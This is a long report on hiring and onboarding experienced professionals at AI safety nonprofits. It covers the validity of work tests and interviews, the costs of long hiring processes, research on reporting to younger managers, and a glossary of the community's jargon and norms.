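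Most of the estimates fell because the earlier ones relied on a statistical correction that was far too large. If an employer hires only people with high test scores, the scores of its staff will be bunched together, and the correlation between score and performance will be lower among them than among all applicants. Researchers usually adjust the figure upwards to make up for this. But Sackett and colleagues point out that about 80% of the studies tested people who already worked for the employer and had been chosen in some other way. Their scores were hardly bunched at all, so the figure needed little adjustment. For work samples, the lower figure comes from a newer collection of 54 studies, 53 of them on existing employees.

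The new numbers are still debated, and critics want considerably larger adjustments, according to *Validity of constructed‐response situational judgement tests in health professions education*, a 2026 review of tests for health professions students. The order of the methods is also less certain than the averages suggest, because how well structured interviews work varies a lot between workplaces, and at the low end they do no better than work samples.

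Even so, the research supports the 15-year professional more than he realized, because it gives employers no reason to treat a work test as the serious part of hiring and the interview as a chat. But it doesn't support senior candidates who would like to skip the test and "just have a conversation." That is an unstructured interview, which at .19 is a much weaker predictor of job performance than the test.

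These averages mix many kinds of jobs and don't separate senior managers from other employees. They also don't show whether a seven-hour test predicts performance better than a two-hour one, which is what Vandermeer and his questioner disagreed about. An employer that has kept its old tests could get some idea by re-marking only the first two hours of work and checking whether the same people would have gone through.

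### Time limits, age and the law

Gruban also objected that the timed tests he took often seemed to favor people with more *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems quickly, which is typically higher in younger people. *Crystallized intelligence*, the knowledge and skill people build up over the years, counted for less.

He is right on the general point. People's average scores on tests of fast reasoning with unfamiliar material decline gradually from early adulthood, while their vocabulary and general knowledge stay steady or improve until about their sixties. These are averages, and people of the same age differ widely.

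Whether the pattern carries over to work tests in AI safety depends on the task. Sorting an unfamiliar inbox in 45 minutes is fairly close to a reasoning test. Finding the mistakes in a nonprofit's budget mostly takes knowledge, and an experienced finance director should be quicker at it than a bright 25-year-old. No employer in the field seems to have published test scores by age, so Gruban's view is still one person's impression, though he has talked to many others in his position. Unless the job itself requires speed, a generous time limit removes the problem with little downside.

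Practice with work tests may matter as much as age. Richards said candidates often underestimate how much recruiters value a plain, direct style and comments on the candidate's own thinking, even rough ones. Someone who has done ten of these tests in two years will know that, but someone who has spent two decades writing finished documents for a board may hand in a clean answer with the reasoning removed.

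Age discrimination law differs between the United States and Britain, where many of these organizations work. In the United States, the federal Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects applicants aged 40 and over, but it covers only employers with at least 20 employees, which excludes most of the technical organizations in the 2025 count. State laws can go further, and California's covers employers with five or more employees. Britain's Equality Act 2010 covers employers of any size and applicants of any age. Under it, a test that disadvantages one age group is unlawful unless the employer can show that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. An employer covered by any of these laws would take a legal risk by rejecting a 55-year-old on the assumption that older people rarely change their minds.

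### Jobs that nobody advertises

Many senior people never get to apply because there is no open application. In *AI safety is maturing*, four participants named personal connections as their most common way of hiring for generalist roles, and all but one of the others implied it. Some had tried open hiring rounds but got few applications, or applicants who didn't know the field well enough.

How common this is overall is guesswork. gergo wouldn't be surprised if 30–50% of paid roles in the movement bypassed traditional open rounds. Conor Barnes of 80,000 Hours replied that it depends heavily on seniority, and estimated more than 80% for senior hires and about 20% for junior ones. Neither gave data. Their estimates also cover more than referrals. gergo's includes volunteers who end up with a paid job and people who raise money for their own projects.

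Organizations run closed rounds partly because open ones take so much staff time and partly because they fear a bad hire. According to gergo, funders care about how an organization treats its staff and may see a dismissal as a warning sign, so employers try hard to avoid hiring someone they might have to dismiss. A referral from a trusted colleague feels safer, but employers interviewed by MATS Research gave very little weight to ordinary academic references because "every professor says their students are brilliant."

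Senior hiring in other industries also relies on networks, as Gruban's career shows, but the people who could vouch for an experienced newcomer work outside AI safety. An AI safety employer could still call these references. A former chief executive who worked with the candidate for six years knows far more about their management than a fellowship mentor would, although the employer has less idea how generous that person's praise usually is. The employer can partly make up for this by asking specific questions, such as what the candidate did when a project ran out of money.

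*A proposed strategy* recommends that employers choose experienced people by their record and approach them directly. It gives the example of Praxis, an event whose organizers went through a decade of debating results and invited the champions to two days of talks on AI safety. The commenter who defended obstacles doubted that an organizer could know before such an event who was committed, and added that brilliant debaters might also very persuasively argue the field into the wrong strategy.

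GiveWell, by contrast, fills a substantial majority of its roles through applications, according to Richards, and rarely opens a public round if it expects to fill the post from a closed one. This spares outside candidates from applying for a job that someone else is already expected to get. GiveWell is larger than most AI safety nonprofits, works mainly on global health and has its own recruiting staff.

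### What an extra stage costs

In an invented example, 20 strong candidates enter a hiring process, and at each stage 15% of those remaining withdraw because they have taken another job, run out of time or lost patience. For simplicity, the employer rejects nobody until the end. About 10 candidates remain after four stages (20 × 0.85⁴ ≈ 10.4) and about 5 after eight (20 × 0.85⁸ ≈ 5.4).

Even when an employer needs only one person, the best of ten candidates is usually better than the best of five. If ability follows a bell curve and people withdraw at random, the best of ten will average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of five 1.16. The employer can't see ability directly, so it gets only part of these gains, in proportion to how well its process predicts performance. To produce an equally good hire, the eight-stage process would have to predict performance about a third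 better than the four-stage one (1.54 ÷ 1.16 ≈ 1.32).

That is a large improvement to expect from four extra stages. Sackett and colleagues found an average correlation with job performance of .47 across every combination of five common selection methods. If the four-stage process matched that, the longer one would have to reach about .62. A third interview that assesses the same things as the first two won't raise the correlation that much.

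The result depends heavily on the invented withdrawal rate of 15% per stage. At 5%, about 16 people would remain after four stages and 13 after eight, and the longer process would need to be only about 6% better. Real figures are scarce. The medical graduate in 2019 abandoned three of 20 applications, one over a visa and two just before a final test or trial. That is 15% per application, so the rate per stage was lower, but the graduate was very motivated and just starting a career. An employer could calculate its own rate from old emails in an afternoon.

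When senior candidates withdraw from a long hiring process, those with other good offers seem more likely to leave first than the least committed, because senior candidates usually have a job already. Those who remain would then be worse than the average applicant. Defenders of long processes hope that the least committed leave first, which would make the remaining candidates better than average.

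Slow hiring also has drawbacks. Seven applicants in the second study commented on how cautious AI safety employers are about hiring, and several contrasted this with the risks the field accepts in grantmaking. A forum commenter who had worked in regulated financial services said that firms there largely accept bad hires as a normal part of business and worry more about empty posts. The comparison is limited, because a bank can absorb a poor manager more easily than a team of six can. But a delay of eight months should still be a serious concern for an organization that expects very powerful AI within a few years.

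### A shorter process

For a senior generalist role, four steps are probably enough:

| Step | Candidate's time | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé and two questions about the job | 30–45 minutes | It is cheap for both sides, and the employer can publish the salary, stages and dates alongside it |
| Structured call | 30–45 minutes | It exposes invented résumés early and lets the candidate ask questions before investing more |
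| One paid work test on a central part of the job | 2–3 hours | It shows actual work, including from people with unfamiliar credentials |
| Structured final interview, then references | 2 hours | It uses the method with the highest average validity and covers what a test can't |

This takes the candidate about six hours, less than the tests alone in the eight-month case. The employer's time is also manageable, since 30 half-hour calls take 15 hours. The main losses are the second test and the trial. If a specific doubt remains about the finalist, a paid day or two with the team can address it, or a short contract can serve as a trial for both sides. Some employers that MATS Research interviewed wanted four-week work trials, but they were comparing these with three-month research fellowships. Few people with a permanent job could do a four-week trial.

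At least one interviewer should know the candidate's profession. A nonprofit with no finance director can ask one from another organization to join for an hour, or ask a board member. That person should also help write the work test. For a head of operations, the test might be to decide what to do first, given a messy set of accounts and three urgent requests.

The final interview can then begin with the candidate's test answers. People who let an AI system do the test will find it hard to explain why they ranked the requests as they did, and people who ran out of time can say what they would have done next. The interviewer can also ask about times when things went wrong. One management consultant with more than 25 years' experience, who was trying to move into AI safety, thought that early timed tests don't show at all how people respond to such problems. He remembered a junior employee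 who made a serious mistake the day before a bid worth over £20 million, admitted it and worked until it was fixed. "Tell me about a serious mistake you made at work" is easy to ask every candidate, and the answers are easy to score.

A candidate invited by the organization can reasonably skip the form and go straight to the call. They should still do the scored steps, because otherwise the employer is comparing one person's reputation with another person's test results. It helps to mention these steps in the invitation.

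The speed of hiring depends only partly on the number of steps. GiveWell used to get many complaints about slow hiring. After it hired dedicated recruiters, it rarely took more than a week to reply at any stage. Richards thought this was one reason why only about a tenth of its recent interview reviews on Glassdoor (two or three reviews) were negative, but GiveWell had also changed how it wrote to candidates.

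Organizations could save candidates more time by sharing results. The Astra fellowship accepts the coding score and references that applicants have already submitted to MATS. One person in the AMA suggested a yearly test of qualities that many EA employers look for, such as reasoning transparency (stating how sure one is and why). An interviewee in the second study described a larger version in the US government, where for years a single assessment made people eligible for two paid years at any federal agency. Senior jobs differ too much for one exam to decide who gets them, but a finance director shouldn't have to prove to five organizations that they can write a clear memo.

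Before starting a long test, candidates can reasonably ask how many stages there are, how long the test actually took previous candidates, whether it is paid, who will mark it and whether the organization already has someone in mind. They can also offer existing work instead, such as a hiring plan with the names removed. Someone who was hiring generalists gave similar advice in reply to Marais, suggesting that candidates show success in the very thing they want to be hired for. But much of a senior person's best work belongs to a former employer, so an hour talking through a past project may be more realistic.

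Candidates can also ask for a longer time limit, a trial held over two weekends or by video, and no contact with their current boss until there is an offer. They don't need to pretend to be certain about the job. A recruiter in the AMA was happy for people to apply with less than a 10% chance of accepting, but hoped the chance would be at least 50% by the later stages.

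## Working under a younger or less experienced manager

An experienced hire may report to someone who is younger, has managed people for less time, or knows less about the hire's profession. Any of these can occur without the others, and they cause different problems.

### Age, management experience and professional knowledge

A younger manager can be very good at managing. If a 33-year-old who has run teams for nine years supervises a 50-year-old, the likely trouble is over status. The older person may expect deference, and the younger one may apologize for making ordinary requests. David Reinstein, who was 48 when he replied to Bar, suggested that older people might also worry that friends and former colleagues would think less of them for taking direction from "a bunch of kids."

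A manager's inexperience causes trouble for staff of any age. New managers tend to set vague goals, put off criticism and notice too late that someone has too much to do. The manager's own age doesn't matter much, since a 55-year-old professor who founds a research institute may never have managed anyone except doctoral students.

A manager who doesn't know the hire's profession has trouble judging the work. A former researcher who supervises a finance director can't easily tell good accounts from bad ones, and may either interfere in small details or approve everything. Chief executives also supervise lawyers and accountants whose jobs they couldn't do, but most have had years to learn when to trust a specialist and when to get a second opinion.

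In AI safety, the manager usually knows far more than the hire about the field's ideas, funders and research, while the hire knows more about their own profession. Each depends on the other for judgments they can't check, which may be uncomfortable for a hire who was used to being the expert at their last job.

### Reports of weak management

In *Some notes on common challenges building EA orgs*, Ben Kuhn (2022) described what he noticed while advising people at a few EA organizations. He came from engineering management at Wave, a company where nearly all the product and engineering leaders were his age or older. At the EA organizations, almost everyone he spoke to was his age or younger, and many were the most experienced person on staff.

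Many managers there were doing the job for the first time. Kuhn thought many of them were smart, hardworking and kind, and that they mostly made mistakes about things that take a long time to go wrong. They coached people too little, avoided giving difficult feedback, and didn't check whether their staff were unhappy or close to burning out.

Almost everyone who managed other managers was also new to it. They planned too late for the staff they would need, promoted the wrong people into management and missed trouble in the teams below them. Some had no skip-level meetings, in which a manager talks directly to their managers' staff. This matters a lot for experienced hires because once an operations director has a staff of four, the executive director is managing a manager, perhaps for the first time.

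Kuhn also found that many leaders hadn't really wanted to manage. He joked that while companies often promote their best engineer to manager, EA organizations promote their best philosopher. This is consistent with Zurek's impression that many leaders of AI safety nonprofits are or were researchers.

Kuhn had low confidence in these observations, which he made in 2022 about EA organizations in general. He thought the largest and most established organizations were less junior. Some of that year's first-time managers now have four years' experience. But most technical AI safety organizations are at most four years old, so they probably have plenty of new first-time managers.

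In the replies, Yonatan Cale blamed leaders who don't think experience is important and so don't look for it. He had helped a well-regarded EA organization hire an engineer for what he considered a key role, and the first draft of its job ad welcomed top graduates of a coding bootcamp. Kuhn asked whether such organizations might want experienced people but fail to find them. Cale had concluded from his examples that they weren't trying to find them, though he gave only a few.

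More recent complaints are similar. In summer 2026 the Generator Residency placed people at Constellation, an office shared by staff from many AI safety organizations. According to one resident, several other residents were surprised by basic problems in working with more senior people. Expectations weren't always clear, communication could be poor, and tasks that weren't urgent sometimes got dropped. Some of the same senior people were extremely effective in an emergency. The resident suspected that people in such a high-stakes field get more credit for responding to crises than for ordinary follow-through.

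These are one person's observations from a single program, and they concern newcomers working with people senior to them, whatever their ages. They don't show whether an older hire has a harder time, though the resident expected mid-career people to notice weak management sooner because they had worked in well-managed places.

The closest thing to testimony from experienced hires is a secondhand account from Patrick Gruban. In his reply to Bar, he said that experienced professionals sometimes complain after starting a job that their expertise isn't valued in an organization whose leaders have little leadership experience. He thought organizations could lose people this way. He gave no numbers, and people who are content with their manager have less reason to mention it to an adviser. It is also hard to separate these complaints from attitudes to age in the wider community.

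### Research on younger managers and older staff

All the research below on *age-inverse supervision*, in which someone reports to a younger manager, comes from workplaces outside AI safety. No published study of it appears to cover AI safety organizations.

*Younger supervisors, older subordinates* (Kunze and Menges, 2017) reports the clearest signs of harm. Kunze and Menges surveyed employees at 61 German companies about the age difference between them and their managers, and asked some of them how often they had felt emotions such as anger and fear in the previous six months. The sample was 7,802 employees, plus 175 top managers who rated their company's performance against its main competitors (Cambridge Judge Business School, *Mind the (‘age-inverse’) gap in the workplace*, 2016). In about a quarter of the working relationships, the manager was younger than the employee (Fradera, *Young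 bosses supervising older workers fosters resentment, harms performance*, 2016).

In companies where younger managers and their older staff were further apart in age, employees reported negative emotions more often. Companies where employees reported more of these emotions performed worse. The link with performance disappeared where employees hid their feelings from their managers, but Kunze and Menges don't recommend hiding feelings as a policy, and Fradera warns that years of suppressing emotions can damage people's health.

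Their explanation is *status incongruence*, which means that someone's rank doesn't match what people expect from their age or experience. Many people have a rough timetable for their career, and a younger boss reminds them every day that they are behind it. *Having a younger boss could hurt job performance* (Los Angeles Times, 2016) quotes the researchers as writing that older employees are "forced to recognize their lack of progress." Colleagues notice the unusual pairing, and the bad feeling spreads.

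A survey like this can't establish what caused what. A company in decline might have both angrier staff and more people over 50 whose careers have stalled.

The explanation also fits career changers poorly. A former hospital finance director who reports to a 29-year-old founder hasn't lost a promotion to that founder, and colleagues in AI safety are used to young directors. The German companies were also mostly much larger than an AI safety nonprofit, with an average of about 128 respondents each. But the nonprofit's small size could make things worse, because in a team of twelve everyone will soon know if the operations director and the executive director don't get along.

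Studies of individual manager-employee pairs have found much less. Truxillo and Burlacu call the results mixed in their review, *Does Age Matter to LMX and its Outcomes?* In a 1989 study of 272 pairs, age differences had no effect on how managers rated their employees' effectiveness, and only a marginal effect on how unclear employees found their roles. In another study, of 35 groundskeepers, those older than their supervisor missed less work and did more to help beyond their formal duties. But that sample is very small, and groundskeeping has little in common with running a research institute.

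Some of the null results may be misleading. *Supervisor-Subordinate Age Dissimilarity and Its Impact on Supervisory Ratings of Employability* (Scholarios and Van der Heijden, 2021) points out that earlier studies often recorded the age gap between manager and subordinate but not which of them was older. If problems arise only when the manager is younger, combining both kinds of pair could hide them.

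In a study of 295 employee-supervisor pairs at a Dutch building company, the more years older an employee was than the supervisor, the lower the supervisor rated the employee's professional expertise and contribution to the wider organization. Three other ratings, including one for flexibility, showed no such pattern. The lower ratings could reflect bias or real differences in the work.

But *Supervisor-subordinate age dissimilarity and performance ratings* (Bozionelos, Epitropaki and colleagues, 2010) found no sign that younger supervisors gave older staff lower ratings. The study covered 394 supervisor-subordinate pairs from information and communication technology firms in three northern European countries. Those firms are probably more like AI safety organizations than a building firm is, though we can't learn much from either study about a nonprofit of ten to fifty people.

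The findings are also mixed on whether time helps. In some research that Truxillo and Burlacu discuss, age seems to matter less as colleagues get to know each other, but at the building company, some of the ratings gaps were larger for pairs who had worked together longer. In the technology firms, the quality of the relationship made a difference. A hire's bad start with a younger manager may therefore not improve with time alone.

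The manager's ability may matter more than the age gap. *My Boss Is Younger, Less Educated, and Shorter Tenured* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined how such a boss affects employees' views of their company's promotion system. When employees considered the boss competent, the boss's age, education and time at the company made no difference to how fair they thought promotions were. When they considered the boss less competent, they thought promotions were fairer if the boss was older and better qualified.

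This research is about views on promotion, and founders aren't promoted into their jobs. But an operations director will still form an opinion on whether the executive director deserves the job. Researchers may base theirs on the executive director's papers, while the operations director mostly sees late replies, unclear decisions and how the executive director runs meetings. A brilliant researcher who manages badly could look much less competent to the operations director.

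*Research Magazine 2023* (2023) summarizes a meta-analysis of 217 studies of first-line and mid-level leaders. The staff of older leaders performed slightly better, but older leaders did slightly worse at their own tasks. These results largely held whatever the age difference between leader and staff. Experience at managing people might explain the better staff performance, but the studies measured age, not experience.

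How secure the employee feels could explain some of the disagreement between studies. McNamara, a researcher at Boston College's Sloan Center on Aging & Work, discusses a 2007 survey of more than 2,000 employees, 12% of whom had a supervisor at least ten years younger. This group generally found their supervisors less supportive than people with older supervisors did. Workers with a very low opinion of their own competence and worth particularly preferred older supervisors. But in another American survey, from 2008, 90% of workers aged 50 and over with a younger supervisor said the supervisor helped them solve problems at work.

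McNamara wonders whether temporary insecurity, for example during layoffs, has a similar effect to lasting self-doubt. If so, a new job in an unfamiliar field could have that effect too. A confident department head may be much touchier a month later, when they have a fixed-term contract and don't understand half of what their colleagues say.

### What the manager and the hire can do

The hire and the manager should agree who decides what before the hire's first day, or soon after. A director at a hospital or a bank has a spending limit and a list of powers, but the manager at a young nonprofit may be a founder who made every decision until last month. With a written list, the two can discuss a specific power when they disagree, and are less likely to end up arguing about respect. The founder will probably break the agreement at some point, most likely by promising someone a job or approving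 a purchase in a hurry. The hire should raise it that day, while it is still minor.

Experienced staff usually work better with goals than with instructions. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, warns in SHRM's *"Strange." "Awkward." "Intimidating."* that a young manager who tells experienced people how to do their jobs is probably making a mistake. A director who has never run a payroll can't give good instructions about it, but they can say that everyone must get the right pay on the 28th and that they want to hear about any problem before the staff do.

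Radical Candor's *So You're Younger Than Your Direct Reports* gives similar advice to a startup chief executive whose operations director was about twenty years older. The writer, who had taken charge of 40 Marines on his first day, recommends setting clear expectations for results, checking the results and ignoring differences in age or experience. Ignoring age seems sensible, but a manager who also ignored experience would waste the main reason for hiring the person.

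Goals can fail if they are too vague ("fix operations") or if nobody revisits them, a real risk with managers who are bad at follow-through. The hire also needs to know the reasons for the goals. Someone told only to cut costs might cancel a researchers' retreat without knowing that two of the organization's main projects began at the last one. In the first weeks, a new director may need detailed guidance about the organization but none about accounting.

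Feedback has to go both ways, and inexperienced managers find it hard to criticize even people their own age. A 29-year-old may say nothing for months about a 52-year-old's long emails, then mention them in an annual review. Feedback is easier if each person brings one specific point to a regular meeting, such as "I needed your decision on the lease by Tuesday." The hire may also benefit. Vlerick Business School's *Older workers benefit more from feedback and support than younger workers* reports that giving feedback and support to colleagues improved older workers' performance more than younger workers'.

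Upward feedback often fails because the hire keeps quiet around a manager who controls their contract. It can also fail because the hire gives too much of it. A manager who hears every week how the hire's former hospital would have done things will soon stop listening, even when the hospital's way was better.

Young managers might also worry about how asking for advice looks. Buengeler, Homan and Voelpel (2016), in *The challenge of being a young manager*, surveyed 83 teams at a German customer sales and service company and counted resignations over the next two months. Under younger leaders, teams that reported more praise and recognition for good work had fewer resignations, but teams whose leaders consulted them more had more. Under the oldest leaders, who were in their forties, more consultation went with fewer resignations. The researchers think staff may take a young leader's questions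 as a sign of inexperience.

The result is a weak reason for a 29-year-old director to stop consulting people, even though the teams were about the right size, averaging eleven people. The link between consultation and resignations was clear only for leaders aged about 24, and at about 27 it just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Few people resigned in two months, and leaders may have consulted more on teams that were already unhappy. An operations director also expects questions about operations. The wording might matter, though. A manager who asks "I'm inclined to hire two people. What would that do to our cash by June?" draws on the hire's knowledge and shows that they have thought about the decision. "What do you think we should do?" is fine occasionally, but an employee who hears it every day may start to wonder who is in charge.

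An outside coach can help a first-time manager with questions they would rather not ask their own staff. Kuhn recommended coaches from outside EA because his own knowledge of the community had rarely mattered when he gave advice. A coach also gives an isolated leader someone to talk to. But most coaches hear only the manager's side, so a leader who complains about a "resistant" operations director may only learn to make that complaint more persuasively. Peter Slattery, replying to Kuhn, suggested advisers who would spend perhaps ten hours a week with a new organization and sit in on supervision meetings. They would see both the manager and the employee, but that is a lot of time for a team of ten to pay for.

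An experienced hire will naturally do some coaching of a less experienced manager, but relying on the hire for this can put them in an awkward position. For example, the manager might ask the hire how to give difficult feedback, and then give that feedback to the hire.

Organizations can also separate people management from technical direction, as engineering companies do when one leader looks after the staff and another makes the technical decisions. Kuhn thought more EA organizations could use someone like a chief operating officer to take over people management from whoever sets the strategy and raises the money. This suits leaders who never wanted to manage and gives their staff a manager who wants the job. But staff can end up with two bosses if the technical lead keeps giving them urgent work that the people manager doesn't know about.

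It also doesn't solve the problem for the chief operating officer, who still reports to the reluctant manager. A board member with management experience could meet the two of them each month, but would need to avoid becoming a second boss.

### A director of 52 and a director of 29

Suppose a research nonprofit of 25 people hires a 52-year-old operations director from a hospital group. She reports to its 29-year-old founder and executive director, a former researcher who has managed people for three years but has never managed a manager or worked with a finance professional. In her first week they agree on this division:

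| Decision | Who decides | Who advises | Who is informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Budget:** the annual total and main priorities | Executive director, with board approval | Operations director | Staff |
| **Budget:** spending within the agreed plan | Operations director | Team leads | Executive director, monthly |
| **Hiring:** research posts | Executive director | Research leads; operations director on cost and timing | Staff |
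| **Hiring:** operations posts, and the process for every post | Operations director | Executive director; team leads | Staff |
| **Strategy** | Executive director | Operations director; research leads | Board and staff |
| **Risk:** legal, financial and employment | Operations director, who can stop a payment or contract | Outside lawyer or accountant | Executive director, the same day |
| **Risk:** publishing research that others could misuse | Executive director | Senior researchers; operations director | Board |

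A month later, a funder offers a single grant of $400,000. The executive director wants to hire three researchers immediately, because he thinks the next two years will matter more than the following ten. The operations director points out that at about $150,000 a year each, they would use up the money in less than eleven months. At the hospital, she would never have given anyone a permanent contract on that basis.

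Her manager decides whether to expand, because that is a strategic decision, but he changes his mind about how many researchers to hire after seeing her figures. Two researchers would cost $300,000 a year, and the grant would last 16 months. She would have preferred to wait for a second funder, and she tells him so once.

He then tells a candidate that she can start on Monday, before anyone has checked whether her visa allows it. Because this is an employment risk, the operations director stops the contract. He is annoyed, mostly because he has to call the candidate. Without the table, he might have blamed the delay on hospital bureaucracy, and the director might have decided that he was too young to run anything. Instead, they only have to settle whether he should make job offers before she has seen them.

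The table could still fail if he calls every urgent purchase a matter of strategy, or if she uses her power over legal risk to block projects she dislikes. The board chair should therefore settle disputes about which row applies. After three months, the two directors could review the decisions they both thought were theirs and change the table. If he has overruled her on most of the decisions in her rows, they have to consider whether the arrangement can continue.

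## Learning the community's vocabulary and norms

Even after agreeing who decides what, the new operations director may struggle to follow her first staff meeting. A researcher might say, "My inside view is that we should expand, but timelines are a crux, and I've updated towards waiting since the funder's call." In ordinary English, this means "I think we should expand, but it depends on how soon very powerful AI arrives, and since the funder's call I've been more inclined to wait."

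No study seems to have followed experienced hires as they learned the community's vocabulary and norms. The evidence consists of a few organizations' descriptions of their own culture, and posts by people who cared enough to write about the subject.

### A short glossary

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Crux** | A point that would change someone's conclusion if they changed their mind about it | "Would we still want the bigger office if half the team worked from home?" |
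| **Prior** | How likely someone thought a thing was before the latest evidence | "Most funders renew, so I expected this one to" |
| **Updating** | Changing one's confidence because of new evidence | "They've canceled two calls, so I'm less sure" |
| **Calibrated** | Right as often as one expects to be | About seven in ten of the things she calls 70% likely happen |
| **Inside view** | A judgment from the details of the case; also, a person's own view before they give weight to other people's | "The move has six steps, so it will take six weeks" |
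| **Outside view** | A judgment from how similar cases turned out | "Our last three moves each took three months" |
| **Theory of change** | The steps by which an organization expects its work to produce a result | "We train officials, they write better rules, and companies report accidents sooner" |
| **Counterfactual impact** | The difference an action makes compared with what would have happened anyway | "Another group would have trained them, so we added little" |
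| **Neglectedness** | How far other people overlook a problem, which can make extra work on it more valuable | "Nobody else is checking this" |
| **X-risk** | Existential risk: a risk of human extinction or of permanently ruining humanity's future | An engineered pandemic that kills everyone |
| **Timelines** | Estimates of when very powerful AI will arrive | "With short timelines, a ten-year lease makes no sense" |
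| **Takeoff** | The period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it | A fast takeoff might last weeks, a slow one many years |
| **P(doom)** | Someone's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction | "Mine is about 10%" |

*Updating* comes from Bayesian statistics, where a formula determines how far new evidence should move a belief. Suppose the operations director thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a funder won't renew a grant. The funder then cancels two calls. She thinks a funder who is leaving is three times as likely to do that as one who is staying, so the odds become 3 to 4, or about 43%. Few people do this calculation in a meeting, and "I've updated" often just means "I've changed my mind." *Terms to clarify when discussing EA*, a list a community member started before a retreat, calls the usual sense "(pseudo-)Bayesian."

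Some of the terms are less exact than they sound. One person's p(doom) may cover only extinction, while another's includes any permanent loss of control over AI, so two people who both say 20% may disagree a good deal. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* warns that people use even "human-level AI" ambiguously. "What are you counting as doom?" is a good question for a newcomer to ask, and others in the room may want to know too.

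### Knowing the idea and knowing the word

Jargon saves time and makes it easier to build on an idea. *Against jargon* (2017), an essay by the philosopher Amanda Askell, accepts this but argues that new terms also make a group harder to join and show who is already an insider. New terms can also make a vague concept feel precise, or an old idea feel new. Askell illustrates this with an invented word, "glopping", which means debating an issue while someone is emotional or defensive. Advice to avoid glopping sounds like a discovery, although people have always known that such debates go badly.

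Askell suggests asking whether everyone present knows the term and whether there is a more accessible way to say it. "Counterfactual impact" is probably worth learning, since it replaces a long clause and colleagues will use the idea constantly. "Backchain" saves almost no words over "plan backwards from a goal." People inside the community also argue about when to use jargon. *When you shouldn’t use EA jargon and how to avoid it*, a set of slides from 2020, gives alternatives to common terms and lists words that its author thinks people should mostly stop using.

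Experienced hires bring their own jargon. *Against jargon* points out that two groups with separate vocabularies may unfairly doubt each other's competence. A researcher who learns that the operations director has never heard of takeoff may wonder if she takes AI seriously. The operations director may have similar doubts about an executive director who doesn't know what an accrual is.

David Kristoffersson, the hiring manager who didn't mind whether applicants knew the phrase "takeoff speed," said when gergo pressed him that he had been talking about language, while gergo was asking about concepts. He thought, for example, that someone interested in his group's jobs would probably understand the idea of *moral patienthood* (whether a being's interests matter morally) without knowing the term. He added that people seem to enjoy using a group's own words, even where standard ones exist, because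 it signals that they belong.

If vocabulary signals belonging, it is a poor test of understanding. According to the first of the 2026 interview studies, committed newcomers may fail to show their commitment because they don't know the language, while candidates who speak it well may only be feigning familiarity. The study doesn't report how often either happens. An interviewer can test understanding more directly by asking, "How does our work reduce the risk, and which step are you least sure about?" A person who understands the organization's theory of change can answer without using that term.

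### What the norms are for

**Stated probabilities** prevent misunderstandings about how likely someone thinks something is. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan had a "fair chance" of success. The officer who chose those words later said he had meant odds of about three to one against. Coefficient Giving's *Operating Values* asks staff to say how confidently they believe something, for example by giving a probability, and why someone might reasonably disagree.

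An outsider may take "I'm 60% sure" as a sign of poor preparation. Her colleagues may think her overconfident when she says "We will deliver in March," although in her old job everyone understood this as a promise to try hard. Some hedges, however, convey very little. Community members add "I guess" or "or something" to show that they are thinking carefully, but according to a glossary for newcomers, "I guess" can become slightly tiresome. A figure like "63%" also means little from someone who never checks how their predictions turned out.

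Open disagreement with leaders can catch mistakes early. Coefficient Giving endorses critical feedback in every direction, including to the leadership team. People who lose an argument should "disagree and commit" by stating their concerns and then putting their full effort behind the decision. They aren't expected to act on feedback from outside their management line, which should reassure an experienced director who receives suggestions about her budget from a much younger researcher.

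Disagreement can be more public than most hospitals would be comfortable with from an administrator. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at the same funder when it was called Open Philanthropy, wrote on the EA Forum as lukeprog that his inside view since 2010 had been that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone. He explained where he differed from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and said that his employer had no single institutional view.

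An organization's page of values describes what it wants to be like, but people who need a reference from it may keep their criticism to themselves even if the page invites it. A newcomer can learn more from what happened to the last person who openly disagreed with the director. The community also admires independent thinking, and some people disagree to display it, so a lively argument may be partly for show.

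The same values page contains two norms that a former department head could easily misread. Everyone is expected to check in frequently, including senior staff. Coefficient Giving says these check-ins are meant to save time and bring in outside perspectives early, but she might assume that her manager doesn't trust her. The organization also strongly prefers a quick, good-enough solution to a slower, polished one, so a carefully formatted plan that took two weeks may be less welcome than she expects.

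**Written argument before meetings** moves much of the debate into a shared document. Someone circulates a proposal, colleagues comment in the margins, and the meeting deals with what remains. Nobody seems to have counted how many AI safety organizations work this way, and the practice isn't unique to them, since Amazon's managers have long begun meetings by silently reading a memo. It leaves a record and helps people who think slowly or dislike interrupting, but it also favors fluent writers and people with time to read. A director who used to settle objections by phone before a meeting may be alarmed by eleven comments on her draft, even though her colleagues commented only because they found it interesting.

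Staff apply **cost-effectiveness reasoning** to small decisions as well as large ones. Suppose the operations director wants an expenses system that costs $6,000 a year. If it saves each of the 25 staff 20 minutes a month, it saves 100 hours a year, at $60 an hour. A researcher who costs $150,000 a year and works 2,000 hours costs $75 an hour, so the system is just worth buying. If it saved only 15 minutes a month, each hour saved would cost $80, and the system wouldn't be worth buying. Coefficient Giving values rough calculations because they help to locate key assumptions, and here the assumption to check is that the system saves each person 20 minutes a month.

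The calculation leaves out the lost receipts and false claims that the system might prevent, and she probably knows more about those than anyone else on the team. She should add them, even if she has to guess, because colleagues may otherwise treat anything missing from the spreadsheet as zero. When people calculate the value of their time before a choice as small as which sandwich to buy, they are mostly showing that they belong to the group.

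### When colleagues are also friends

The resident who noticed poor follow-through at Constellation, the shared office, also described how easy it is in the San Francisco Bay Area to live, work and eat lunch with AI safety people, go to an AI safety event in the evening and spend the weekend with friends from the field. The resident liked much of this. It makes collaboration easier and an unusual career less lonely. Employers may encourage it too. Coefficient Giving, for example, wants its staff to "build real friendships across teams and roles."

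It also makes the subject hard to escape. In a recent survey of about 80 people working on AI safety and other causes, 68% had difficulty switching off from work and 59% reported burnout. The sample was small and self-selected, and the survey can't show that the social life was responsible. But the resident described someone who already struggled to separate work from the rest of life and burned out quickly in a place where even the housemates worked on AI.

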